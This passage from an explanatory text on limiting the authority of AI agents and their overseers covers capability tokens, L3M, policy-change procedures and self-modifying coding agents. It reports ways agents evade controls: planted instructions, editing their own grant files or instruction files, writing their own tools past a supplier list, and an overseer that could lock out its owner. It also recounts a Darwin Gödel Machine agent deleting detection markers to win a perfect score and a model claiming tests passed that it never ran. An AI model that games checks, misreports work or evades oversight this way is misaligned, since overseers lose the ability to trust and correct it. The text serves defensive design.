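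A fixed matrix records only rights, so it does not cover influence, such as when the planner has no right to send email but requests that the mail module send something. It also prevents the planner from delegating, so a sub-agent would have to wait for the owner to give it access to the invoice folder. Many agents start sub-agents constantly, so their designers need rules that let rights move within known limits.

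One such set of rules is the take-grant model, which has two special rights, "take" and "grant". A subject that may take from another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject that may grant to another can give it any right of its own. The designer cannot add conditions to these rules. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a method for deciding whether a subject could acquire a given right, in time proportional to the size of the system.

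For a variant of this model, *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) describes a limit on the spread of rights that can be found without a search. Two subjects are connected if either can grant rights to the other. The connections divide the subjects into groups, and rights never spread from one group to another. If the planner can grant rights to the coder and there are no other connections, the planner might obtain the coder's access to the accounts, but never the mail module's permission to send. If the overseer could also grant temporary permissions to the planner, the overseer, planner and coder would be in one group, and the method could no longer rule out the planner acquiring the overseer's rights. The method is cautious, since some of the transfers it does not rule out may be impossible.

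### Limits on what a module can hand on

Attenuation is a rule for delegation under which a module can pass on only authority that it has. When a parent module starts a child, the child's grant is the overlap between the role that the parent asks for and the parent's own grant. Let $R_n$ be the role requested at step $n$, $G_n$ the resulting grant, and $\sqcap$ the overlap. Then, with Shajari's sign $\preceq$ for "is contained in",

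$$G_n = R_n \sqcap G_{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G_n \preceq G_{n-1} \preceq \dots \preceq G_0.$$

Suppose the planner can read the invoice folder and call the coder, and it starts a sub-agent whose role includes reading invoices and browsing the web. The sub-agent gets only the permissions that the planner and the role share, so it can read invoices but can't browse the web or call the coder. The same rule applies to each further sub-agent, so none of them has more authority than the planner, however long the chain becomes.

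Attenuation stops a child from getting more authority than its parent, but the child can still get the same amount, as Codex's sub-agents do when they inherit the main assistant's permissions. The rule also has to treat quantities separately, because copied limits add up. If the planner may have twenty messages sent each day and gives the same limit to five children, the children can send a hundred between them. To keep the total at twenty, the planner has to divide its allowance among them. The chain of inequalities holds only for the grants as they were when the children started. If the owner later narrows the planner's grant, its children keep their old permissions unless the system checks again.

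Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has a similar rule. A user who creates or edits a role, which is a named set of permissions, can include only permissions they already have. An administrator can exempt a user from the rule by granting the "escalate" permission, so anyone who relies on the rule has to check who has that permission.

Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, offers a different kind of limit called a permissions boundary, a policy that sets the most a user can do but grants nothing itself (*Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*). The user can perform an action only if both the boundary and an ordinary permissions policy allow it. In the documentation's example, an administrator named María lets Zhang create accounts for new staff, but only with a boundary she wrote, and she doesn't let him edit or delete that boundary or his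 own. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary to a new user, the request to create the account fails. When he gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full control over permissions, Nikhil still can't create another user, because the boundary doesn't allow it.

María's arrangement keeps Zhang from changing his own limits, but it isn't attenuation, because he can create a user with access to the company's file storage, which he doesn't have himself. AWS acknowledges that María in effect trusts Zhang with that storage. He can also reset other users' passwords, so he could log in as someone he created. His own boundary and the one María wrote for new users together limit what he can bring about.

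The boundary also has exceptions. Some stored items, such as passwords in AWS's secrets service, have their own access policies. If such a policy names Nikhil, he can read the secret even though his boundary doesn't list it as permitted. An explicit prohibition in the boundary would stop him, so an owner who relies on a boundary has to write out prohibitions for the things that matter most.

### A kernel with a proof

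A system can also enforce limits with capability tokens, unforgeable values that a program must present to perform an operation and that define the operation's scope. A program's tokens correspond to its row in the access matrix. seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), controls access this way. It keeps the tokens in memory that only the kernel can change, so programs can use their tokens but cannot forge new ones.

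In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about seL4 and checked the proofs by computer. Because a running system may have hundreds of thousands of tokens, the theorems refer to a simpler policy that sorts programs and data into labelled components and lists what each component may do to the others. Under the integrity theorem, a kernel call changes memory and kernel data only in ways the policy allows for the calling component. Under the authority confinement theorem, if all the tokens in the system are within the policy before a call, all of them are within it afterwards.

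The theorems assume that the tokens are within the policy at the start and that the calling component does not have complete control over any other component. Sewell and colleagues left the proof of a correct initial set-up for later. If two components share a channel that can carry tokens, each counts as having complete control over the other under the theorems, so the designer has to place both under one label. The take-grant model uses the same cautious grouping.

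A component whose job is to change other components' permissions fails these conditions. Sewell and colleagues' example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications. A large, untrusted copy of Linux passes data between the terminal and the selected network. When the user switches networks, a small manager program shuts down that copy and starts a new one with access only to the other network. The theorems guarantee limits on what the Linux copy can do, even though nobody has verified its millions of lines of code. They don't cover the manager, which has access to both networks, so someone has to verify its behaviour separately.

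On seL4, the theorems could cover an office overseer that only answered requests. An overseer that handed out tokens would be in the manager's position, and the owner would need a separate argument that it hands them out correctly.

The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines, and it builds on an earlier proof that seL4's code meets its specification. It covers the kernel's C source code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the compiled program matches that source code. The 2011 theorems concern who can change data, not who can read it. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues extended the verification to information flow for all 8,830 lines of C.

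### L3M: tokens for agents

seL4 limits programs, whatever they contain. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon that applies the same idea to the individual tools of a language-model agent. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs, so they could prove things about the code that actually runs. They assume that an attacker has already planted text that the model obeys, and ask what the model can then do.

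Each agent has a grant with separate entries for the network, the command line, starting sub-agents and so on. L3M stores the grant in a part of a shared repository that the agent never writes to. When the agent starts, L3M reads the grant and creates one token for each kind of authority in it. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs requires a token as an input. For example, the function that fetches a web page needs a network token, which lists the sites the agent may reach. The fetching tool checks the address against the list, and the part of L3M that makes the connection checks it again.

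If an agent has no network token, the fetching tool isn't among its options. A tool can't create the token for itself, because only the file that defines a type of token can construct one. Each time someone builds L3M, a checker rejects any program that tries to get around this rule. Planted text can therefore change what the model requests, but not which tokens it has.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that no agent can grant authority to itself, and that a child's initial grant is never broader than its parent's. If the parent asks for more than it has, L3M rejects the request instead of trimming it. They also proved a limit for the whole family of agents, which consists of the first agent's grant, the parents' working branches in the repository, and each ancestor's mail permissions. The first agent's grant alone would be too narrow a limit, because a child receives access to its parent's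 own working branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list.

Grants can change after an agent starts, and L3M compares each new grant with the authority of whoever issues it. A grandparent could therefore give an agent authority that its parent lacks. The theorem still limits the agent by the first grant in the family, but not by every ancestor's grant. It also doesn't cover grants that a human makes later.

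L3M handles quantities by lending. A parent's budget is a number of model calls, and it can lend part of that budget to its children. If $p$ is the parent's limit, $c_i$ the amount lent to child $i$, and $p'$ what the parent can still spend, then

$$\sum_i c_i + p' \leq p.$$

A parent that has 100 calls and lends out 30 and 50 can spend at most 20 itself. The proof covers one round of loans. To cover a whole run, it would need a further argument about later loans and repayments.

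### Tools that an agent writes for itself

An L3M agent can write a program and add it to its own tools. In the same situation, the office coder got around the supplier list by writing its own email function. L3M prevents this by running the new program with the tokens its author already has.

The program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, and L3M makes three checks before accepting it. L3M first examines the text for forbidden constructions, before Lean processes it, because processing a Lean program can run code. It then checks that the program uses only the operations it declared. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails this check. Finally, L3M offers the program to the model only if the agent's tokens cover everything the program declared. Such a program can't call the model or run a command line. It can start sub-agents, but only under the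 same limits as its author.

Eisenach and colleagues summarise this as "Capability grows; authority does not", where "capability" means ability. For example, an agent that repeatedly searches a folder for unfinished work can turn the search into a program, which saves many model calls without giving the agent access to anything new.

The limit depends on who may edit L3M. A change that breaks one of the theorems won't compile, but an agent that could edit the source code might weaken the theorem instead. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that when an agent tries to improve L3M, someone else has to control the specification and the tests.

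### Dividing work with grants

L3M also uses grants to separate duties. An agent may edit a build script, the list of commands for compiling a program, but only a human can approve it. The approval covers a digest of the exact text, so any later edit cancels it. One agent can build a program in a container, an isolated software package, and another can run it, but neither can both change the program and run it.

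Another arrangement protects an agent that has to act on web pages anyone can edit. A small program gives the page to a new sub-agent, which has no access to the project or the network, and asks whether the page reports a certain kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes that word to the main agent. An instruction planted in the page can take over the sub-agent, but it can pass at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per page to the main agent, provided timing and failures carry no extra information. It could still make the sub-agent give a wrong answer. L3M doesn't require this arrangement, which gives no protection if the main agent also reads the page.

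### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems for agents. Every version used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The score is pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Version | Pass@3 | Model calls per success | Tokens per success (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
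| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with command line, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with command line, reviewed, deadlocks approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with command line, reviewed, deadlocks refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without command line | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M without command line or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

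In the version without a command line, L3M can undo each tool's effects or a token limits them in advance. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that these tools achieve about two-thirds of what the command line does. That is true of the pass@3 scores, but the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, which is closer to half. Agent-written programs made a difference of 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37.

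Claude Code solved many more tasks than any version of L3M. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the difference in token use to L3M's lack of tuning, since L3M used about as many tokens with the command line as without it. Some of the difference in tasks solved may come from the restrictions, because Claude Code's command line could reach the network, while L3M's ordinary command line runs in a sandbox without network access.

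In the reviewed versions, a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each command-line request. If it objected, the agent could choose another method, withdraw the request or defend it. A request still in dispute after another round would normally go to a human, but the tests used a preset rule that either approved all such requests or refused them all. These deadlocks made up 2.4% of reviewed requests. The agent switched to a safer tool in about another 6% of cases and withdrew about 2% of requests. Review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds per request. It had no clear effect on the number of tasks solved.

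The reviewer initially approved about two-thirds of the requests. When it objected and the agent defended the request, the reviewer dropped its objection about nine times in ten. Its objections may mostly have been mistaken, or the agent may have been persuasive. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it contained no attacks and nobody checked whether the reviewer was right. Anthropic hid the agent's prose from its classifier because it feared such persuasion. Eisenach and colleagues don't rely on the reviewer as a barrier, and expect the tokens to hold even when the reviewer is wrong.

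### What L3M leaves unproved

The theorems cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine an agent, but they haven't proved it, and they claim no theorem about the safety of a whole session. The checker that runs when someone builds L3M enforces the rule that nobody can forge a token, but they haven't proved that rule either. They also haven't proved that a malicious program can't affect the computer while L3M is loading the program. The trusted computing base includes Lean's compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the model provider's service.

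Tokens also don't limit what an agent does with information it is allowed to read. An agent that can read a secret key and publish files can put the key in a file and publish it. One remedy is to split the work between an agent that can read the private data but has no network access and another that can reach the network but not the data. If the first can send the second only messages that total exactly $k$ bytes, and there is no other channel between them, then at most $8k$ bits of the private data can get out, however much the second agent sends. For 200 bytes, that is 1,600 bits, which is still enough for many passwords. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

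The most serious exception is a permission called "wild", which gives an agent a command line with no sandbox. L3M leaves it off by default. An agent with this permission needs only one command to reach the file containing its own grant. The theorem that no agent grants authority to itself doesn't prevent this, because the command never passes through the code the theorem describes. Review is then the only remaining safeguard, and the human who starts the session can switch it off.

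## Who may change the overseer, and how

The human who starts an L3M session can switch off its reviewer, and the office owner can edit her policy file whenever she likes. If nobody could change an overseer, nobody could update its supplier list or repair defects like those in Jing's gate. But a change to the overseer affects every later decision, so a forged or careless change can do far more damage than one bad approval. A policy change procedure is the legitimate way to change the overseer's rules, code or scope.

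### One supplier, step by step

Suppose the overseer has refused ten messages to a printing firm that started supplying the office last month.

The overseer writes a proposal containing the ten refused requests and the exact line to add to the supplier list. Any module may propose a change, because a proposal has no effect by itself. The refusals are weak evidence for the change, though. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

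The office bookkeeper reviews the proposal. She phones the firm on the number in its contract, since an attacker who forged the invoices would also have chosen the phone number on them. She also reads the new line itself, because the overseer's description of it may be wrong.

A test program then replays recorded requests under the old policy $P$ and the new policy $P'$, and lists the requests $q$ in the log $L$ that get different answers:

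$$D = \{q \in L : P(q) \neq P'(q)\}.$$

In a log of 3,000 requests, $D$ should contain only the ten messages to the printing firm. If it contains others, the new line may cover more than intended, for example every address at a public mail provider. The log holds only requests that modules made under the old rules, and a planner that had been told it could not write to strangers may seldom have tried. The owner therefore adds invented requests that must still be refused, and the overseer does not help choose them.

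The bookkeeper and the owner each sign a digest of the new policy together with its version number, so a later edit would invalidate both signatures.

An installer, a small program with its own user account, puts the new policy in place. It checks only that both signatures are valid and that the version number is higher than the current one. Only the installer can write to the policy file, so the owner can no longer edit it by hand, but someone who steals her password can no longer rewrite the policy alone. Before replacing the file, the installer logs the version, the digest, the proposer, both signers and the test result.

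If the new entry turns out to be a mistake, the owner and the bookkeeper roll it back by signing the text of version 41 as version 43. The overseer then cancels any unused approvals it gave under version 42. Reinstalling version 41 itself would be dangerous, because an overseer that accepts an older version once will accept it again. Anyone who kept a copy of an old signed policy could then bring back a supplier the firm dropped years ago.

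### Two human signatures in AAM/5C

Goujon proposes a procedure of this kind for large companies. His reference model, AAM/5C ("Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities"), divides the steps of an ordinary action among different components. One agent proposes the action, a rule engine decides on it under signed policies, another component issues a short-lived token, and an enforcement point checks the token before the action runs.

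In AAM/5C, a human policy engineer drafts and tests each policy change. Two other people must sign it: the "Intent Architect", who sets the limits of the agents' autonomy, and the "Policy Auditor", who may not draft the policies they audit. A separate authority then seals the text with its own key, in a repository where agents have no write access. Each new policy gets a higher number, called an epoch, and enforcement points reject tokens from revoked epochs. Like the office, AAM/5C rolls back a policy by publishing the old content under a new epoch.

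Goujon argues that a compromised agent cannot rewrite the rules used to judge it, because an attacker would have to compromise two distinct human identities. He also says an attacker could get around this by compromising the component that makes the decisions, one that supplies the facts for them, or the system of keys and signatures. He calls the argument heuristic and says that a machine-checked proof "remains to be produced". Such a proof would rule out any routes he overlooked, but it could not establish that the two people read what they sign.

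Goujon says his main defences lack a strong countermeasure to two threats. One is an insider who signs a malicious policy, which the enforcement point cannot tell from a good one. Separate key holders and the second signature help only if the other signer objects. Goujon suggests treating a refusal rate of zero as a warning sign in ordinary decisions, and an owner could apply the same test to her reviewers. If the bookkeeper has approved every proposal for a year, she may have stopped checking them.

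In Goujon's central cost estimate, which rests on assumed figures, human governance accounts for 60% of the yearly running cost and the language models for 7%. The roles are justified only in a large system, so a small firm would have to make do with two people and the installer.

### A rule update that crashed the machine

Software companies often review code carefully but treat the rules that the code reads as mere data. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, worked this way in July 2024. It tested new versions of its Windows program extensively and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new kinds of attack for the program to look for. An automatic validator checked these files, which then went to all customers at once, whatever version policy they had chosen.

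On 19 July one such file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike (2024), in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, traced the crash to a type of rule that it had defined with 21 input fields, although the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules specified a value for that field, which made the program read past the end of its list of inputs. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

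Several checks had missed the mismatch. The validator checked updates as if the program would supply 21 values. The tests of the rule type accepted any value in the last field, and the successful earlier updates had not tested that field because none of them used it. Replaying an office log has the same weakness when a new policy uses a condition that no old policy used.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed at every restart before they could fetch the correction, so people had to delete the file by hand. A rollback that depends on the broken program may not work, which is a good reason to keep the office installer separate from the overseer. CrowdStrike's remedies included checking the length of the list, testing with a wider range of rules, and releasing rule files to a few machines at a time.

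In an office agent, a new line in the policy file deserves as much testing as a new version of the overseer. A gradual release also limits the damage from errors that the tests miss. The owner could apply a new policy to one module for a day before applying it to the others.

### Tightening and loosening

Some changes are too urgent for the full procedure. If an attacker takes over a supplier's mail account on a Friday evening, the overseer should not have to wait for two signatures before it stops sending statements there. Many designs therefore allow quick changes only if they make the overseer more restrictive.

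In Shajari's notation, a change from authority $A$ to $A'$ is a tightening when $A' \preceq A$, meaning that the old authority contains the new one. Any other change, such as replacing one supplier with another, loosens the policy in at least one respect. The overseer can't rely on the wording of a change to tell which kind it is, because deleting an entry from a list of permitted addresses tightens the policy, while deleting one from a list of blocked addresses loosens it.

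The argument for letting an overseer tighten its own rules is that it cannot gain authority by doing so. An attacker who tricks it into tightening them can cause refusals but cannot get a forbidden message sent. The usual objection to judging one's own case is also weaker when the judge can only rule against itself. Goujon applies the same asymmetry to information. In AAM/5C, an agent's reports about itself may add restrictions but never lift them. In his example, a sales agent that reports low confidence in its alignment with company goals gets a lower limit on discounts, but reporting high confidence does not raise the limit.

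AAM/5C applies the rule to policy changes as well. Loosening the policy requires both signatures beforehand, but either signer can tighten it at once and notify the others afterwards. The signer can only use options that the signed policy already contains, such as lowering a ceiling. Because the signer is human, this is a weaker permission than letting the overseer tighten the policy.

Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" automatically narrows an agent's permissions during a task and never widens them. For example, an agent that reconciles a firm's accounts each night loses its connections to the payment processor and outside support staff once it receives protected data, but it can still post a summary to the finance team. The owner decides in advance which events narrow which permissions. Lost permissions return only in a newly authorised task. A person reviews any proposal to widen the rules,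 and the change can affect only future tasks.

Small restrictions can add up. The earlier arithmetic about persistent mistakes also applies to tightening, so an overseer that rarely tightens its rules by mistake, but cannot loosen them again, can still make a large share of its decisions with too little authority. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet will block harmless work along with harmful work, and proposes using those refusals as evidence for better rules. His ratchet also resets with each task, which limits how much loss can build up.

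Goujon justifies quick tightening by arguing that a refusal creates no new security risk. That is true if security means only preventing forbidden acts. But an overseer that stops a payment run halfway can leave some staff unpaid, and a forged warning could make it cut off every supplier on the day bills are due. CrowdStrike's rule was also intended as a tightening, because it was meant to catch more attacks, so it would have qualified for the fast route.

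An overseer could also tighten the rules about who may correct it. Suppose it flags the owner's account as suspicious and stops accepting policies with her signature. It has gained no new permissions, but nobody can now overrule it. The overseer should therefore be able to tighten only the rules on what the modules may do, and must not be able to restrict the owner's access to the log, the installer or the off switch.

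With that exception, a sensible rule for the office would let the overseer suspend a permission for 24 hours and tell the owner. If she does nothing, the permission returns. The owner set the time limit in advance and the overseer cannot change it, so the overseer is not loosening its own rules when this happens. The owner would have to choose a longer period for permissions whose misuse would do serious harm, because an attacker could wait out the suspension.

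Claude Code treats its users' instructions in a similarly lopsided way. Anthropic specifies that when a user sets a limit in conversation, the agent cannot lift it by deciding for itself that the condition for lifting it has been met. To clear a block, the user has to name the specific action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once.

### Rules that stay still during a decision

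A change can arrive while the overseer is making a decision. Computer security dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula built a mathematical model of military secrecy for the US Air Force. In the model, each user has a clearance and each file has a classification. Users may not read files above their clearance or write what they know into files with a lower classification. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state and follows these rules at every step stays secure.

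McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) showed a weakness in this result with an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever anyone asks for a file, System Z lowers every user and file to the lowest level and then grants the request. Each state it reaches obeys the rules, because everyone may read files at the lowest level, so the system satisfies the theorem even though anyone can read any file.

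The tranquility principle closes this gap by restricting changes to the labels. Its strong form forbids label changes while the system runs, and its weak form allows only those that don't break the security policy. For instance, a user's level might rise as she reads more secret files, which stops her from writing to public ones. The Trust Ratchet narrows an agent's permissions in much the same way. An overseer that can edit its own supplier list resembles System Z, since each message it sends complies with the list at that moment.

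The principle also shows that tightening permissions needs care. If the owner raises the classification of a file that a module already has open, and the system checks access only when a file is opened, the module can keep reading. Silverlock withholds the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the narrower permissions. The office overseer can take a simpler approach. It reads the policy version once at the start of each request, decides the whole request under that version, and has the executor check just before sending that the version is still current. If it isn't, the request starts again.

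### How coding agents protect their own settings

Coding agents need these protections every day because their ordinary work is editing files, and their own settings are files too. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex protect those settings in different ways.

Claude Code's list of protected paths includes the project's settings folder, the stored copy of an organisation's rules, and a settings file elsewhere on the disk that the program reaches through a link. It also includes files that look unrelated, such as the scripts that run whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that could edit such a script could add a command that would run later under the user's own account, outside Claude Code's checks.

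In auto mode, Claude Code sends writes to protected paths to the classifier even if the user's rules allow them, because it checks for protected paths before it applies those rules. In modes that ask for approval, it prompts the user, who can allow edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the write goes ahead.

As an exception, the agent may write text files in its memory folder without review, unless the user started the session in a restricted mode. These notes can change the agent's behaviour but do not grant it permissions. The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file that holds a project's instructions, when judging actions, but Anthropic does not list it by name among the protected files. Unless Claude Code guards the file in another way, an agent that may edit it can influence the evidence the classifier sees.

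Codex relies on the operating system to restrict what the agent can change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default mode lets the agent write in the working folder but makes three folders inside it read-only, including the one for Codex's settings. The restriction covers everything in those three folders, whichever program the agent uses. It protects the settings folder when that folder exists, so a cautious user might create an empty one before starting. The agent can still ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Either a person or a reviewer model then decides, and the reviewer model is instructed to look for lasting damage to security.

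Anthropic also offers operating-system protection, in a separate sandbox program that blocks writes to several of these files without user configuration. The comparison is therefore more about defaults than about companies. A classifier can allow a legitimate edit to a settings file, but it can also be wrong. A read-only folder blocks all of the agent's edits, so the owner has to make any legitimate ones herself.

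Users can remove the protection in both products, through Codex's full-access option and Claude Code's bypass mode. An organisation can block these options for its staff. OpenAI does this internally for Codex with a central file that permits only the read-only mode and the mode limited to the working folder.

However, users can sometimes override central rules. The University of Vermont tells its staff that nobody can override a central Claude Code rule that denies access to a file. But that rule governs the program's built-in reading tools, while a separate list governs what commands in the sandbox may read. On that list, permissions take priority over prohibitions, and users can add permissions. If an administrator tightens only the sandbox list, users can loosen it again.

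### Where the checking ends

The overseer checks the modules, the installer checks changes to the overseer, and the operating system keeps the modules away from the installer. But somebody can replace the operating system, and somebody issued the keys that the installer trusts. Adding another checker only raises the question of who can change that one. The chain of checkers can't go on forever. If it forms a loop in which two parts check each other, an attacker who changes both goes unnoticed. Otherwise, it has to end at something that people trust without a further check inside the system.

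This end point is the root of trust. In L3M it includes the human who writes the first agent's grant. It may also be a key in a small device that signs only when someone presses a button, or a chip that starts only software with a particular signature. Ending the chain there concentrates the remaining trust in one place that the owner can make small, keep out of the agent's reach, and inspect by ordinary means, though it doesn't make the root trustworthy.

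Goujon's AAM/5C model has five service keys, and no person or program may hold two of them. He does not specify how to store the keys, but says that none of the model's guarantees hold if the storage arrangement fails. He also points out that a lost key blocks the system, while a stolen one makes it arbitrary. Making theft harder can make loss more likely, so an owner has to consider both.

Suppose three people hold keys and any two can sign a change. Over a year, each key has an independent 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands. The attacker needs at least two:

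$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7%. Now suppose each person is available 90% of the time, again independently. The firm cannot make a change when two or all three are away:

$$3(0.9)(0.1)^2 + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8% of the time. Other arrangements give different balances:

| Who must sign | Attacker can sign a change | Firm cannot sign a change |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% |
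| Both of two people | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Two roles, each with a deputy | 1.0% | 2.0% |

AAM/5C gives each human role a main holder and a deputy, so the last row applies to it if either can sign for the role at any time. Deputies cut the delay from 19% to 2%, but give an attacker twice as many keys to target.

With the same numbers, if any one of three people may quickly tighten the policy, the chance that none of them is available is only 0.1%. But an attacker who steals any one of their keys can also tighten it, and the chance that at least one key is stolen is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$. This is another reason for emergency restrictions to expire.

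Independence is the weakest assumption here. If all three people keep their keys on laptops that the same technician maintains, one event can expose all of them. Even a 1% yearly chance of such an event would raise the two-of-three risk from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Most of the risk would then come from the shared cause, so adding signers would barely help.

### Companies that revise their own rules

AI developers write rules for themselves that resemble an overseer's policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that this version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, the company would not pause if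 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests could not yet show clearly enough when a model crosses a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

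These reasons may be good. A promise that a company expects to break offers little safety, and a public revision with reasons is better than quiet neglect. The revision also followed some of the steps of a proper procedure, with a version number, a date and a published text. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. However, the company bound by the policy still made the final decision, and it loosened the rule. The competitive argument is also hard to limit to one occasion, because a pledge to pause has an effect only when pausing would hurt the company, and a close competitor is one of the main reasons it would.

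Sawaf considers this structure defective even when a particular revision is good. Companies can see inside their systems but are not independent, while regulators are independent but need the companies to give them access. Financial auditors and drug regulators show that an outside body can have both independence and access. Sawaf proposes a judgement layer connected to a running AI system but outside the developer's control. The paper does not test such a layer, and a company could reasonably worry that it would expose secrets.

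Commitments made in September 2026 go some way towards outside access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

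An embedded evaluator can find out whether a company follows its policy, and may make it harder to change the policy quietly, but this doesn't give the evaluator control over the policy. In the office, a bookkeeper who could read the log and complain to the owner would be useful, but the installer would still accept a policy without her signature. An evaluator's position depends on who chooses and pays for it, whether the company can end the arrangement, and above all whether a looser policy can take effect over the evaluator's objection. A contract or a law could require the evaluator's consent, but under a purely voluntary commitment, the company can change both the policy and the evaluator's role.

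## Agents that rewrite their own code

The procedures for changing an overseer are designed for rare changes, each approved by people. In some research systems, an agent instead rewrites its own code repeatedly, and a program keeps the versions that do well on a test. No person approves a change before the next round builds on it, so safety depends heavily on which parts the agent can edit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

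In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Even without the Löbian obstacle, nobody can produce such proofs for a modern agent. For example, a new testing tool might confuse the model that has to use it, even if the tool seems sure to help a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment.

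Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program around a language model, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. An archive holds this agent and its descendants. In each round, a selection program picks a parent from the archive. A language model receives a fixed prompt with the parent's code and its log from a benchmark task, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement to its own code, producing a child. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

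Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks that guided the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents mostly improved their tools and working methods. Later versions could replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best one. These changes still helped when the agents ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

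Two comparisons suggest that both self-editing and the archive mattered. When the first agent did all the editing, gains soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would not have produced it.

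The lower score on all Polyglot tasks is expected after a long search on a small test. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 agents each have a true success rate of 30%. On 50 tasks, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50} \approx 6.5$ percentage points. The best of the 80 would typically score about 45%, although it is no better than the others. Reporting the final result therefore requires tasks that were not used to choose the winner.

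### What stays outside the agent

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can change their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the archive, the selection program or the scoring. Each agent runs in a sandbox with a time limit, and the archive records its ancestry for later review. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But they warn that a benchmark may not measure everything people want from an agent, such as security, and that repeated self-modification could amplify a flaw the benchmark misses.

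They kept the archive and the selection program fixed mainly because letting agents improve them would have needed far more computing, and they leave that for future work. But their safety discussion also suggests exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest, which would be an overseer in the sense used here. The scoring program already does part of this, since it can keep a broken version out of the archive, but it uses only benchmark results.

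### A perfect score without a solution

A smaller experiment showed the limits of protecting only the scoring program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this fault.

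To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The scoring program gave up to 2 points per task, one for avoiding imitation and one for using tools in every call to the model, and averaged the scores over three tasks.

In 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

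The agents could not see or edit the scoring functions while modifying themselves, but the scoring program relied on a log written by the agent's own code. An overseer has the same problem if the modules it oversees can alter its inputs. It would be safer for the program that runs the tools to keep the log, outside the code the agent can edit. Hiding the scoring functions helped, since agents gamed the score more often when they could read them, but the perfect score came from a run in which the functions were hidden.

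### Hyperagents

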